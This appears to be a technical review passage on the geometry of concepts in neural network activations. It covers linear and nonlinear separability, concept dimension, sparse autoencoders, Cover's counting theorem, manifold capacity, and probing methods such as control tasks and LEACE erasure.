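# Nonlinear Separability and Varying Intrinsic Dimension of Concepts in Neural Network Activations

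## Concepts as regions of activation space

A neural network turns every input into vectors of numbers called activations. Inputs that share a property, such as being a noun or showing a church, produce activations that occupy some region of the space of all such vectors. The region's shape matters to anyone who wants to find the property inside the network, because most tools for finding it are based on the assumption that the region has a particular shape. Researchers ask in particular whether a single flat boundary can divide the region from everything else or whether the boundary has to bend. They also ask how many dimensions the region has, since one concept may need a single number to describe it while another in the same layer needs thirty.

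### From tokens to points

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, first splits text into tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining the insides of models to non-experts. The transformer looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was there before, as in the update rule that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives for token $i$ at layer $\ell$:

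$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)})$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the vector after attention has added its share. The running total is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation. A text of 100 tokens in a model of 40 layers therefore gives 4,000 activations, each of them a point in a space with as many axes as the vector has numbers, often thousands. Vision transformers work the same way, with patches of an image in place of pieces of text.

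To represent a concept geometrically, a researcher picks a layer, runs many labelled inputs through the network and marks each activation as having the concept or not. The concept is then defined as the set of activations marked as having it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) defend this definition in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They point out that a direction does not pick out any inputs until someone adds a threshold, and that in practice people interpret a unit of a network by looking at the examples that activate it most.

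A concept's region is defined by the label, model, layer and dataset together, and changing any of them can change its shape. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an example from a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the model's activations to tell white stones from black, and got only 62–75% accuracy. With the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, the same kind of classifier reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers, so the poor separation had come from the choice of labels.

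### Flat boundaries and curved ones

A hyperplane is a flat boundary, such as a line in a plane or a plane in three-dimensional space. It consists of all points $x$ with $w \cdot x + b = 0$, for some vector $w$ and number $b$. A concept is linearly separable when all of its activations lie on one side of some hyperplane, where $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, and all other activations lie on the other side.

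Seven concepts can be pictured as small round clusters of dots on a sheet of paper, all the same size, with one in the middle and six spaced evenly around it. A straight line can separate any of the outer six from the rest, but it can't separate the middle one, because even a line that passes close beside it leaves at least three outer clusters on the same side as the middle cluster. A circle or a hexagon drawn around the middle cluster does separate it. The middle concept is therefore nonlinearly separable, meaning that a boundary can isolate it from its neighbours, but a single straight line can't.

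Whether a linear boundary can separate the middle cluster from the other dots depends on the coordinates. If each dot is raised to a height equal to its squared distance from the centre, the sheet becomes a bowl with the middle cluster at the bottom, and a horizontal plane can separate it from the rest. A later layer of a network could compute this height, so a concept may be nonlinearly separable at one layer and linearly separable at the next.

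Researchers usually study such questions with probes, which are classifiers trained on frozen activations to predict a concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. A linear probe that succeeds has found a separating hyperplane, at least for the data used. Researchers need careful tests to conclude anything more from its success or failure.

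Shapes like the middle cluster occur in trained networks. One entry in Lee and colleagues' table of evidence describes how gated recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, encode a token's position in concentric layers. Distance from the centre indicates the position, and no flat boundary can isolate an inner layer.

### How many dimensions a concept has

The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it. One angle locates a point on a circle, so a circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. The linear dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the set, or nearly all of its variance. A circle fits in a plane but not on a line, so its linear dimension is 2. Lee and colleagues list circles among the known representations in language models, such as those for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2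 small and Mistral 7B.

The gap between intrinsic and linear dimension can be much larger. A helix has intrinsic dimension 1 and linear dimension 3, and a curve that keeps turning in new directions can have a linear dimension in the hundreds, even though one coordinate is enough to locate any point on it. The two dimensions are equal for a flat set, and papers often use "intrinsic dimension" for either one.

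The definition of linear dimension requires a judgement about how much counts as "nearly all". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warns against assuming that the few directions in which a curved set varies most describe it fully. He suspects that the remaining variation, though it looks like noise, may be essential for keeping the points at the right distances from each other.

Heterogeneity means that concepts in the same layer have different dimensions. Suppose a layer encodes how favourable a film review is as a position along a short segment, while the activations for "church" vary in thirty directions, for style, building material, camera angle, weather and so on. Locating a point takes one number in the first set and thirty in the second. This difference in dimension doesn't determine whether concepts are linearly separable. A flat boundary can divide a segment from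 a thirty-dimensional ball some distance away, while the seven clusters on paper all have the same dimension and no straight line separates one of them from the rest.

### What "linear" means

Much of the interest in these shapes comes from the linear representation hypothesis. In the form popularized by *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents, has a direction $W_i$ in activation space. When several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) also states the hypothesis as a weighted sum of feature vectors. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue that a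 linear code is natural for a network because most of its computation consists of linear functions.

The phrase has quickly become common, but people don't agree on what it means. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch calls the hypothesis folk wisdom and identifies at least three distinct meanings that people have given it.

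*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. Separation is the claim that a hyperplane divides activations with the concept from activations without it. Direction is the claim that changing the concept, with everything else held fixed, always moves the activation along the same line, though possibly by different distances. Addition is the even stricter claim that the change adds the same vector every time. If $\phi(z)$ and $\phi(z')$ are the activations before and after the change, direction requires $\phi(z') - \phi(z) = \alpha v$, where $v$ is fixed and $\alpha$ may vary, and addition requires $\phi(z') - \phi(z) = v$.

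A line can separate two concepts even when the direction from one to the other varies between inputs. Suppose pictures of two dots sit at (0, 0) and pictures of three dots at (3, 1), while the handwritten digit 2 sits at (10, 0) and the digit 3 at (7, 1). The horizontal line at height one half separates the twos from the threes. But going from two to three means moving by (3, 1) for dots and by (−3, 1) for digits, which is nearly the opposite direction. Adding the dot displacement to a digit 2 gives (13, 1), which is on the correct side of the line but far from any real 3.

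Something close to this happens in real vision models. Sonthalia and colleagues examined 46 of them, comparing the step from two to three across dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They scored how well the individual steps line up with an estimated common direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In a model trained by ordinary supervision, the score was 0.50 within pictures of dots and 0.04 when they applied the direction from dots to fingers. Across all the models, directions within one kind of picture always scored above a random baseline, but directions applied to another kind did so in only 46.9% of cases. No two photographs differ in number alone, so the researchers had to pair the most similar ones, which adds some error. But the same pairing gave clear directions within each kind of picture, so bad pairs probably don't fully explain the low scores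 between kinds.

Linear separability is also a weaker condition than the label being a linear function of the activation. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) gives an example with activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, where the concept is present only in the last two. A threshold at 5/2 separates the two groups, but no formula $ax + c$ gives the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, because getting 0 at both 1 and 2 forces $a$ and $c$ to be zero.

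A concept may not be linearly separable even if it always adds the same vector to the activation. If concept A adds 1 to a one-dimensional activation and concept B adds 2, the activation is 0 with neither concept, 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with both. No single threshold separates the values with A (1 and 3) from those without it (0 and 2). This happens because the two features share one dimension, an extreme case of what Elhage and colleagues call superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a large space, the feature directions can be almost perpendicular, so each feature only slightly interferes with reading the others.

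A concept with several dimensions contradicts the idea that every feature is a single direction, but Olah thinks the hypothesis can do without that idea. He writes in Anthropic's update that the 2022 definition conflated being one-dimensional with behaving linearly, and that the linear behaviour is what matters. Features must combine by addition, and scaling a feature must change only its intensity. Weekdays arranged in a circle can meet both conditions, provided that weak and strong representations of Tuesday lie on the same ray from the origin. On this reading, varying dimension does little to undermine the hypothesis.

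When a concept is not linearly separable, linearity in the sense of separation fails for that concept, layer and data, but addition may still hold, as with A and B on the line. The onion is a stronger counterexample. If moving outward along a ray changes which position a token has, then scaling changes the meaning rather than the intensity, and linearity also fails in Olah's sense. One such concept is enough to refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, but not the weak form, that some are. Lee and colleagues criticise the weak form because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some".

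### Sparse autoencoders and the origin of the pairing

The assumption of a particular shape matters most in practice in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train on the activations of a larger one to break them into recognisable parts. An encoder computes $z = g(Wx + b)$, turning an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers, the latents, most of which are zero. In the simplest version, $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and other versions differ mainly in the choice of $g$. A decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = Dz + b_d$, a weighted sum of stored vectors, one for each active latent, plus a constant. Training uses no labels. It reduces the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping few latents active at a time, for instance by penalising the sum of their values. Researchers hope each latent will represent one concept.

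The F1 score measures how far a given latent fulfils that hope by treating it as a detector for the concept. Precision ($P$) is the share of the activations the latent is active on that belong to the concept, recall ($R$) is the share of the concept's activations that the latent is active on, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. For example, if 100 tokens are nouns and a latent is active on 120 tokens, 90 of them nouns, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is about 0.82. A latent that was active on every token would have perfect recall, but its low precision would lower its F1.

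Zhang and colleagues explain that a ReLU latent is active on one side of a hyperplane. A latent that covers the middle of the seven clusters therefore also covers at least three of the outer ones. Its precision is at best one quarter and its F1 score at best 0.4, however long it is trained. A latent that is active in a round region could reach an F1 score of 1 on the same data.

The pairing of separability with dimension comes from *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had already described onions and circles, but this paper treated the two properties as two ways an SAE's built-in assumptions can be wrong. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a plain-language account, contrasts whether a statement is true, which may need one dimension, with a role-playing narrative, which may need many. An SAE that always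 uses the same number of latents cannot suit both. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends the argument to whether an SAE should treat a concept as a set of directions that span its shape or as landmark points scattered along it.

A ReLU latent readily activates for the middle cluster, but it also activates for the neighbouring clusters, so the plain-language account goes too far in saying that a latent will never activate for a concept whose shape does not fit. Either way, a researcher who checks each latent and finds none specific to churches may conclude that the network does not represent churches, even though they occupy their own region, which the tool could not outline.

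## When a flat boundary is enough, and how to test it

A flat boundary, or hyperplane, can strictly separate two finite sets of activations exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains the set and has no dents or holes. For dots on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Every point of a set's convex hull is a weighted average of the set's members, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for every member of one set and negative for every member of the other, it has the same signs throughout their hulls. A point in both hulls would need both signs, so no hyperplane can separate sets whose hulls meet. When the hulls don't meet, take the closest pair of points, one from each hull. The hyperplane through their midpoint, perpendicular to the line that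 joins them, separates the sets. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the criterion that also covers concepts with infinitely many points.

Linear programming can determine whether a hyperplane separates two given sets of activations. It finds either such a hyperplane or a weighted average of one set that equals a weighted average of the other, which proves that no separating hyperplane exists. One mislabelled noun among the verbs is enough to make the convex hulls overlap. Adding data can also only enlarge the hulls, so two concepts that are separable on a thousand activations may not be separable on a million. For these reasons, researchers usually report a probe's accuracy on new data rather than whether the sample is separable.

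### Circles, rings and shells

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Tuesday at (1, 0), then Monday and Wednesday have an x-coordinate of about 0.62 and the other four days have smaller ones. The vertical line x = 0.8 therefore separates Tuesday from the other six days. A line can also separate any other single day, or any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest.

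Hindupur and colleagues list the circles of weekdays and months among their evidence for nonlinear separability, but a circle supports this only if the strength of the representation varies enough. For example, if Tuesday at full strength is at (1, 0), a weak Tuesday at (0.5, 0) lies inside the polygon that the other six days form at full strength, so no line can separate all Tuesdays from all other days.

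No line can separate alternate points on a circle from the points between them, because the convex hulls of the two sets overlap. If the twelve months lie on a circle, for example, the odd-numbered months form one hexagon around the centre and the even-numbered months form another. With four points, the hulls are the two diagonals of a square, which cross in the middle. This is the XOR problem, in which a concept is present when exactly one of two features is. A line also can't separate a ring from a cluster at its centre, because the ring's hull is the whole disc, which contains the cluster.

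Several flat boundaries together can isolate some concepts that a single one cannot. Zhang and colleagues show that an intersection of finitely many half-spaces can isolate a finite concept exactly when no other activation lies in the concept's convex hull. Three lines can isolate the central cluster by forming a triangle around it. Six lines can isolate the odd months, with each line cutting off one even month. No number of lines can isolate the ring, because any intersection of half-spaces that contains the ring also contains its centre.

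A line can separate the central cluster from any one cluster on the ring, so a researcher who tests concepts in pairs will find every pair separable. The researcher has to test each concept against all the others together to discover that no line separates the central cluster from the whole ring.

An extra coordinate can also remove it, as the height of the bowl did for the seven clusters. The points $x$ on a sphere with centre $c$ and radius $r$ satisfy

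$$\|x\|^2 - 2c \cdot x + \|c\|^2 - r^2 = 0,$$

which is a linear equation in $x$ and $\|x\|^2$. Adding the squared norm as a coordinate therefore turns every spherical boundary into a flat one, wherever its centre is. Concentric shells of radius 1 and 2 end up at heights 1 and 4, and a horizontal hyperplane at 2.5 separates them. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) describes the general recipe, which is to apply a nonlinear map and then look for a hyperplane in the new space.

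### Activations on a sphere

Suppose that all activations have the same length $R$, so that they lie on a sphere around the origin. The squared norm is now constant, and a round boundary is already flat. For a point $c$ on the sphere,

$$\|x - c\|^2 = 2R^2 - 2c \cdot x,$$

so being within distance $\varepsilon$ of $c$ is the same as having $c \cdot x$ of at least $R^2 - \varepsilon^2/2$. If a concept's activations fit in a small ball around $c$ and no others do, a hyperplane can always slice them off, however many other clusters surround them. It can also slice off any single activation.

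This is relevant to transformers because most language models rescale an activation before passing it to attention or an MLP. RMS normalisation, a common form, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives every activation of width $d$ the length $\sqrt{d}$. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which stretches the sphere but doesn't affect linear separability as long as no gain is zero. In such activations, a flat boundary is enough to separate a tight cluster, but a concept made of scattered clusters can still need a nonlinear one, as the odd months do even though they lie on a circle.

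Vector lengths vary in the raw residual stream, so one cluster can lie inside the convex hull of the others. The same concept may be nonlinearly separable in the raw stream but linearly separable in the normalized vector that the next layer reads. Suppose two classes form circles of radius 1 and 2 around the origin in the first two coordinates, and the third coordinate is always 1. No plane separates the circles. Scaling every vector to length 1 changes the third coordinate to about 0.71 for the inner circle and 0.45 for the outer one, so a threshold of 0.6 on that coordinate separates them. Without the third coordinate, the same scaling would map both classes onto one circle and erase the difference between them.

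Anyone who claims that a concept is nonlinearly separable therefore has to say which of the two vectors they mean. For instance, an onion in the raw stream is an obstacle for a tool trained on that stream, but it may not be one for the model.

### How many labelings a hyperplane can produce

A hyperplane can separate almost any small set of points in a large space, whatever their labels. Thomas Cover worked out how small in 1965. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. There are $2^N$ ways to divide them into two classes. Hyperplanes through the origin can produce

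$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

of these. If the hyperplane may also shift away from the origin, $d + 1$ replaces $d$.

The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Each separable labeling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some hyperplane that produces it passes through the new point. This constraint removes one dimension, so $C(N, d-1)$ labelings extend in both ways, and $C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$.

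For four points in a plane, no three on a line, the count is $C(4, 3) = 14$ of 16 labelings when the separating line need not pass through the origin. If the points form a square, the two missing labelings give each pair of opposite corners its own label. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the missing labelings give that point one label and the other three the other.

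*Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that every labeling is separable when the number of points $N$ is at most the dimension $d$. Exactly half of the labelings are separable when $N = 2d$, which is 256 points for activations of width 128 and 1,536 for width 768. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows that if randomly labeled points are added one at a time, the number that remain separable averages $2d$. In high dimensions, the share of separable labelings drops abruptly around this threshold. For width 768, the normal approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes on the theorem, gives the following shares.

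| Activations | Labelings that a hyperplane can produce |
|---|---|
| 768 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,500 | 82% |
| 1,536 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 5% |
| 1,700 | 0.003% |

If a hyperplane perfectly separates nouns from other words in 1,000 activations of this width, that is almost no evidence about nouns, because a hyperplane would also have separated a random split of the same activations. Using more activations than the threshold doesn't remove all doubt. The count gives every labeling equal weight, and nearly all labelings are close to half and half, so it understates how easily a hyperplane can separate a rare concept.

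The same formula can be used to measure how far a linear separation of the existing points determines the label of a new one. A separable labeling leaves the new point's label open if the data would remain separable with either label. In a large space, nearly all separable labelings do this below the threshold. Above it, the share is about $1/(N/d - 1)$, or one in nine when there are ten times as many points as dimensions.

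Experiments on word embeddings show that the same properties can pass one test for a flat boundary and fail another. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* uses 300-dimensional embeddings of 532 words and 76 properties that people had listed for them. Most of the properties are linearly separable, but this is weak evidence because, by Cover's formula, about 99.9% of random labelings of 532 such points are separable too. Linear probes also did well on words outside their training data. For the median property, a word with the property scored higher than a word without it 95% of the time. No formula $w \cdot x + b$ returned the labels 1 and 0 exactly for any of the properties.

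Cover's assumption of general position often fails for activations, which may fill only part of the space. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to data made up of several low-dimensional parts. The threshold is then twice the linear dimension of the smallest part, since a data set could come from that part alone. Because the threshold depends on linear rather than intrinsic dimension, a one-dimensional curve has a threshold of 600 if every stretch of it spans 300 dimensions.

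If activations lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, a hyperplane that perfectly separated 1,000 of them by label would be strong evidence that a flat boundary is enough. Real activations probably never lie exactly in such a subspace, and even faint noise in the remaining directions puts the points in general position. A hyperplane can then use that noise to fit the labels. Testing the hyperplane on new data guards against this.

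### Regions instead of points

Cover counted labelings of points, but a concept is a region. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2018) extends the theory to regions, each of which must lie wholly on one side of the hyperplane. Manifold capacity, $\alpha$, is the largest number of regions per dimension for which at least half of the possible labelings are separable, and it equals 2 for single points.

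The extreme case is a region that extends without limit in $D$ directions. A hyperplane with such a region on one side has to be parallel to all $D$ of them. With $P$ regions in $N$ dimensions, this takes up $PD$ dimensions and leaves $N - PD$ in which to separate what are now $P$ points. Cover's threshold then gives $P = 2(N - PD)$, so

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{1 + 2D}.$$

For $D = 2$ this is 2/5, the value that *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) quotes for two-dimensional linear manifolds.

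Regions of limited size fall between the two extremes. Chung and colleagues summarise each region by its effective dimension $D$ and its effective radius $R$, measured relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. When $R\sqrt{D}$ is large, capacity is roughly $(1 + 1/R^2)/D$ regions per unit of width. A layer of width 768 therefore has room for about 15 regions of dimension 100 if their radius is 1, and about 38 if it is one half, compared with 1,536 single points.

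Capacity therefore falls as the concepts in a layer gain dimensions, because hyperplanes can divide fewer of them into two arbitrary groups. *Separability and Geometry of Object Manifolds in Deep Neural Networks* (Cohen et al., 2020) found that capacity in image classifiers rose from early layers to late ones as the radius and dimension of the classes fell.

Capacity can also reveal differences that a probe misses. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral 3 evaluate 256 nested true-or-false expressions step by step. They grouped the activations by the value of one step and computed $N^*$, the smallest number of random dimensions to which they could reduce the activations while keeping the two groups linearly separable. Capacity is $2/N^*$. It rose sharply just before the model wrote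 the step's result, fell, and rose again, less strongly, when a later step required that result. A linear probe's accuracy, however, stayed high long after the first peak.

With 256 activations in a space of thousands of dimensions, every labeling is separable, so a plain test of separability could not have shown these changes. Chun and colleagues prefer capacity partly because it requires no training and no choice of settings. But it also uses no held-out data, so it needs a baseline. For 256 points without structure, Cover's threshold gives an $N^*$ of about 128 and a capacity of about 0.016. Only a capacity well above that indicates that the network has arranged the activations by the label.

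### Measuring a failed separation

When no hyperplane works, it helps to know how badly separation fails. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, propose a measure that requires the boundary to keep every activation of the target concept $A$ on one side and counts how many activations of the other set $B$ remain there with it:

$$s(A, B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\min_{H \supseteq A} |B \cap H|.$$

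Here $H$ ranges over all half-spaces that contain $A$. The score is 1 when a hyperplane separates the sets, and it can be negative.

The measure depends on which set is the target. Suppose each of the seven clusters from the earlier example has 100 dots. A half-plane that contains the middle cluster also contains at least three outer ones, so the middle cluster's score is $1 - 300/100 = -2$. If the six outer clusters are the target, a half-plane that contains them all wrongly includes only the 100 dots in the middle, so the score is $1 - 100/600$, or about 0.83. A user who wants to catch every case of a concept would face many false alarms when the middle cluster is the target and few when the outer clusters are.

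Wei and colleagues prove that an affine map leaves the score unchanged if it sends different points to different points. A layer's weights alone therefore usually can't make a concept separable, but the nonlinearity that follows can. Suppose the target activations are at −1 and 1 on a line and a competitor is at 0. The map from $x$ to $(x, -x)$ doesn't make the targets separable, because the three points still lie on a line with the competitor in the middle. ReLU then puts the targets at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the competitor at (0, 0), so the line on which the coordinates add up to one half separates them. A nonlinearity can also undo a separation. Wei and colleagues leave open what normalisation does when the scaling depends on the input.

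They applied the measure to a vision transformer trained on 100,000 images in 200 classes, testing each class against all the others. After training, they could certify 177 classes as exactly separable just after the nonlinearity in the first MLP, but only 7 just before it. From the third MLP on, they could certify 177 both before and after the nonlinearity. The other 23 classes may or may not be separable, because the search for a boundary gives only a lower bound on the score.

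These figures are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, partly because the images were the network's own training data. Even before training, the researchers could certify about 65 classes as separable after the first nonlinearity and more than 100 in later layers, so part of the separability comes from random weights and a nonlinearity acting on small classes.

### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

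The most direct test for a curved boundary is to train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and compare them on new data. If the linear probe makes no errors on a large sample, a nonlinear probe cannot improve on it. If the linear probe fails and the nonlinear one succeeds, the boundary is probably curved.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, checked this on data with a known answer, the four corners of an XOR problem placed in 64 dimensions. A linear probe got 50.1% right, about the same as guessing, while a quadratic probe, which can also use products of two coordinates, got 100%.

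Results from language models are harder to interpret. Lee and Kondor tested how well probes detect whether a verb agrees with its subject in number, using three sizes of the Pythia language model. They trained linear probes for grammatical properties on each word, then combined the scores for subject and verb. They report AUROC, the probability that a true case scores higher than a false one (0.5 is chance). In the largest of the three models, a linear combination reached 0.755, a quadratic formula with all possible terms reached 0.872, and a much smaller quadratic formula built around a single product of two linear functions reached 0.955. The full quadratic formula overfitted, matching its training data almost perfectly but doing worse on new data.

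The gap between linear and nonlinear probes thus depends on which nonlinear probe a researcher picks, and a weak result from one nonlinear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. Agreement is also a relation between two tokens, true when both are singular or both are plural. The experiment shows that comparing the two tokens requires a product, but not that any concept has a curved boundary within the activations of a single token.

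A linear probe may also perform poorly because the training set is too small, the optimiser stopped early, or the label is the wrong one to probe for. In the Othello model, for example, linear probes worked better when "mine" and "yours" replaced black and white. The F1 scores of sparse autoencoder latents are even less direct evidence, since a low score may only mean that training did not produce the right latent.

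### Control tasks

A high score can mislead too, if the probe has memorised its answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random class that it keeps in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's class. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

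Each word must keep the same random label every time it appears. If each occurrence got a new random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and the control would not measure memorisation.

Cover's theorem explains why a linear probe can do well on such a task. If the occurrences of each word form a tight cluster, 1,000 words in 768 dimensions behave much like 1,000 points, and a hyperplane can separate them under nearly any assignment of classes. The probe also works on new sentences, because new occurrences of a word fall in the same cluster. This works for fewer words when the clusters are looser, as manifold capacity predicts.

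A control task therefore estimates how much of a probe's score could come from recognising words, but it can't determine the shape of a concept. Low selectivity doesn't rule out a real boundary either, since a probe that is able to memorise may still have learned the rule. In that case, testing the probe on words that weren't in its training data is a better check.

### Erasing the linear information

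Another approach is to remove everything a linear probe could use and then see whether a nonlinear probe still succeeds. *LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced a method for doing the removal. When the activations with a concept and those without it have the same mean, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for the convex losses normally used in training. LEACE therefore makes the smallest affine change to the activations, measured by average squared distance, that gives both groups the same mean.

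Equal means also imply that the concept is not linearly separable, because each group's mean lies in its convex hull, so the two hulls share a point. The converse is false, since two groups can have different means and still have overlapping hulls. A linear probe may therefore do better than chance even when no hyperplane separates the groups.

The odd and even months have the same mean, the centre of the circle, so LEACE would leave them unchanged, and a suitable nonlinear probe would still tell them apart. The test correctly identifies this concept as nonlinearly separable, but a probe can also succeed after erasure when the original concept was linearly separable. Suppose activations with a concept are at (5, 1) and (5, −1), and those without it are at (0, 3) and (0, −3). A vertical line separates the two groups. LEACE removes the first coordinate, but a nonlinear probe can still use the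 second, whose absolute value is 1 in one group and 3 in the other.

Success after erasure proves that the activations carry some information about the concept that linear probes can't use. To establish that the concept is nonlinearly separable, a researcher also has to show that linear probes failed before the erasure. The guarantee covers training loss but not the accuracy of every possible threshold. For example, if one group has values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

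### Whether a strong probe can find anything

All tests with nonlinear probes face the objection that a powerful enough probe can learn almost any function of the activations, so its success reveals more about the probe than about the network. Many researchers use only linear probes for this reason.

Lee and Kondor reply that there are options between linear probes and unlimited ones. A network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. If two models give identical scores to every input through a linear final layer, then under mild conditions their last activations differ only by an invertible affine map. They argue that a fair family of probes should therefore give the same results in both models. It should also be limited, meaning that a finite number of coefficients describes every probe in it. Lee and Kondor prove that, apart from the trivial family that contains only zero, the only families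 with both properties are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

A linear probe is a polynomial of degree 1, and polynomials of degree 2 can separate XOR and concentric shells. The lowest degree that works therefore measures how far a concept is from being linearly separable, and it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. A probe restricted in a way that does depend on the coordinates can fail badly when they change. Lee and Kondor fitted a probe that used only 50 products of coordinates. When they changed the coordinates and kept the same 50 products, its predictions became far worse than a constant guess, while the full quadratic probe carried over almost exactly.

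Alternating labels on a circle show that a probe's degree limits what it can separate. With $2N$ points, probes of degree $N - 1$ stayed at chance for every $N$ from 2 to 8, while probes of degree $N$ got at least 98.5% right. The lower-degree probes couldn't fit even the training points, because a polynomial of degree $k$ changes sign at most $2k$ times around a circle and alternating labels require $2N$ changes. Separating odd months from even months arranged on a circle would therefore take degree 6.

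This answers the objection better in two dimensions than in hundreds. A quadratic formula on 768 coordinates has 296,065 coefficients. By Cover's theorem, it can fit about half of all labelings of 592,130 points in general position, and nearly any labeling of noticeably fewer points. A full quadratic probe can therefore memorise most data sets that researchers use. Lee and Kondor's small formulas, built from a few products of linear functions, greatly reduce this problem. Researchers who use the full version still need to test it on new data and run a control task with the same type of probe.

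The symmetry that singles out polynomials is also exact only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker, richer or approximate symmetries, which could justify other families of probes. Most claims about curved concepts are about these middle layers, where polynomial degree is a reasonable convention that no theorem yet supports.

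## How the dimension of a concept is estimated

Researchers estimate the dimension of a concept in two main ways. They estimate its linear dimension from how widely the variance of its activations spreads over perpendicular directions, and its intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring activations.

In both cases the researcher has only a sample of activations, but intrinsic dimension is a property of the larger set from which the sample comes. The sample has no intrinsic dimension of its own because, as Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, one can always draw a single curve through all the points of a dataset. Estimating the larger set's dimension requires assumptions about that set, usually that it is nearly flat and evenly dense over short distances. Most problems with the estimates arise because activations don't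 meet these assumptions.

### Counting directions of variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of activations varies most. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \ldots$ of the covariance matrix, and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is the share of the total variance in direction $i$. Three common measures turn these shares into a dimension. The threshold count is the smallest $m$ for which

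$$p_1 + \ldots + p_m \ge \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is often 95% or 99%. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

and the entropy measure is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

If the variance spreads equally over ten directions, the participation ratio, the entropy measure and the threshold count at 95% all equal 10. They differ when the shares are unequal.

| Shares of variance | 95% count | 99% count | Participation ratio | Entropy measure |
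|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 6%, 3.5%, 0.5% | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| ten directions with 9% each, 500 with 0.02% each | 260 | 460 | 12 | 20 |

In the second row, 500 faint directions together hold only a tenth of the variance, but they account for nearly all of the threshold count and barely affect the participation ratio. Another rule described by Binnie and colleagues keeps only directions with above-average variance, and would give 10. An answer of 10 or 12 is better if the faint directions are noise, but the higher counts are more accurate if, as Olah suspects, these directions keep the points of a curved set at the right distances from each other. A statement such as "nouns have dimension 40" therefore means little without the measure and the threshold. Hindupur and colleagues, for example, use a 99% threshold for parts of speech.

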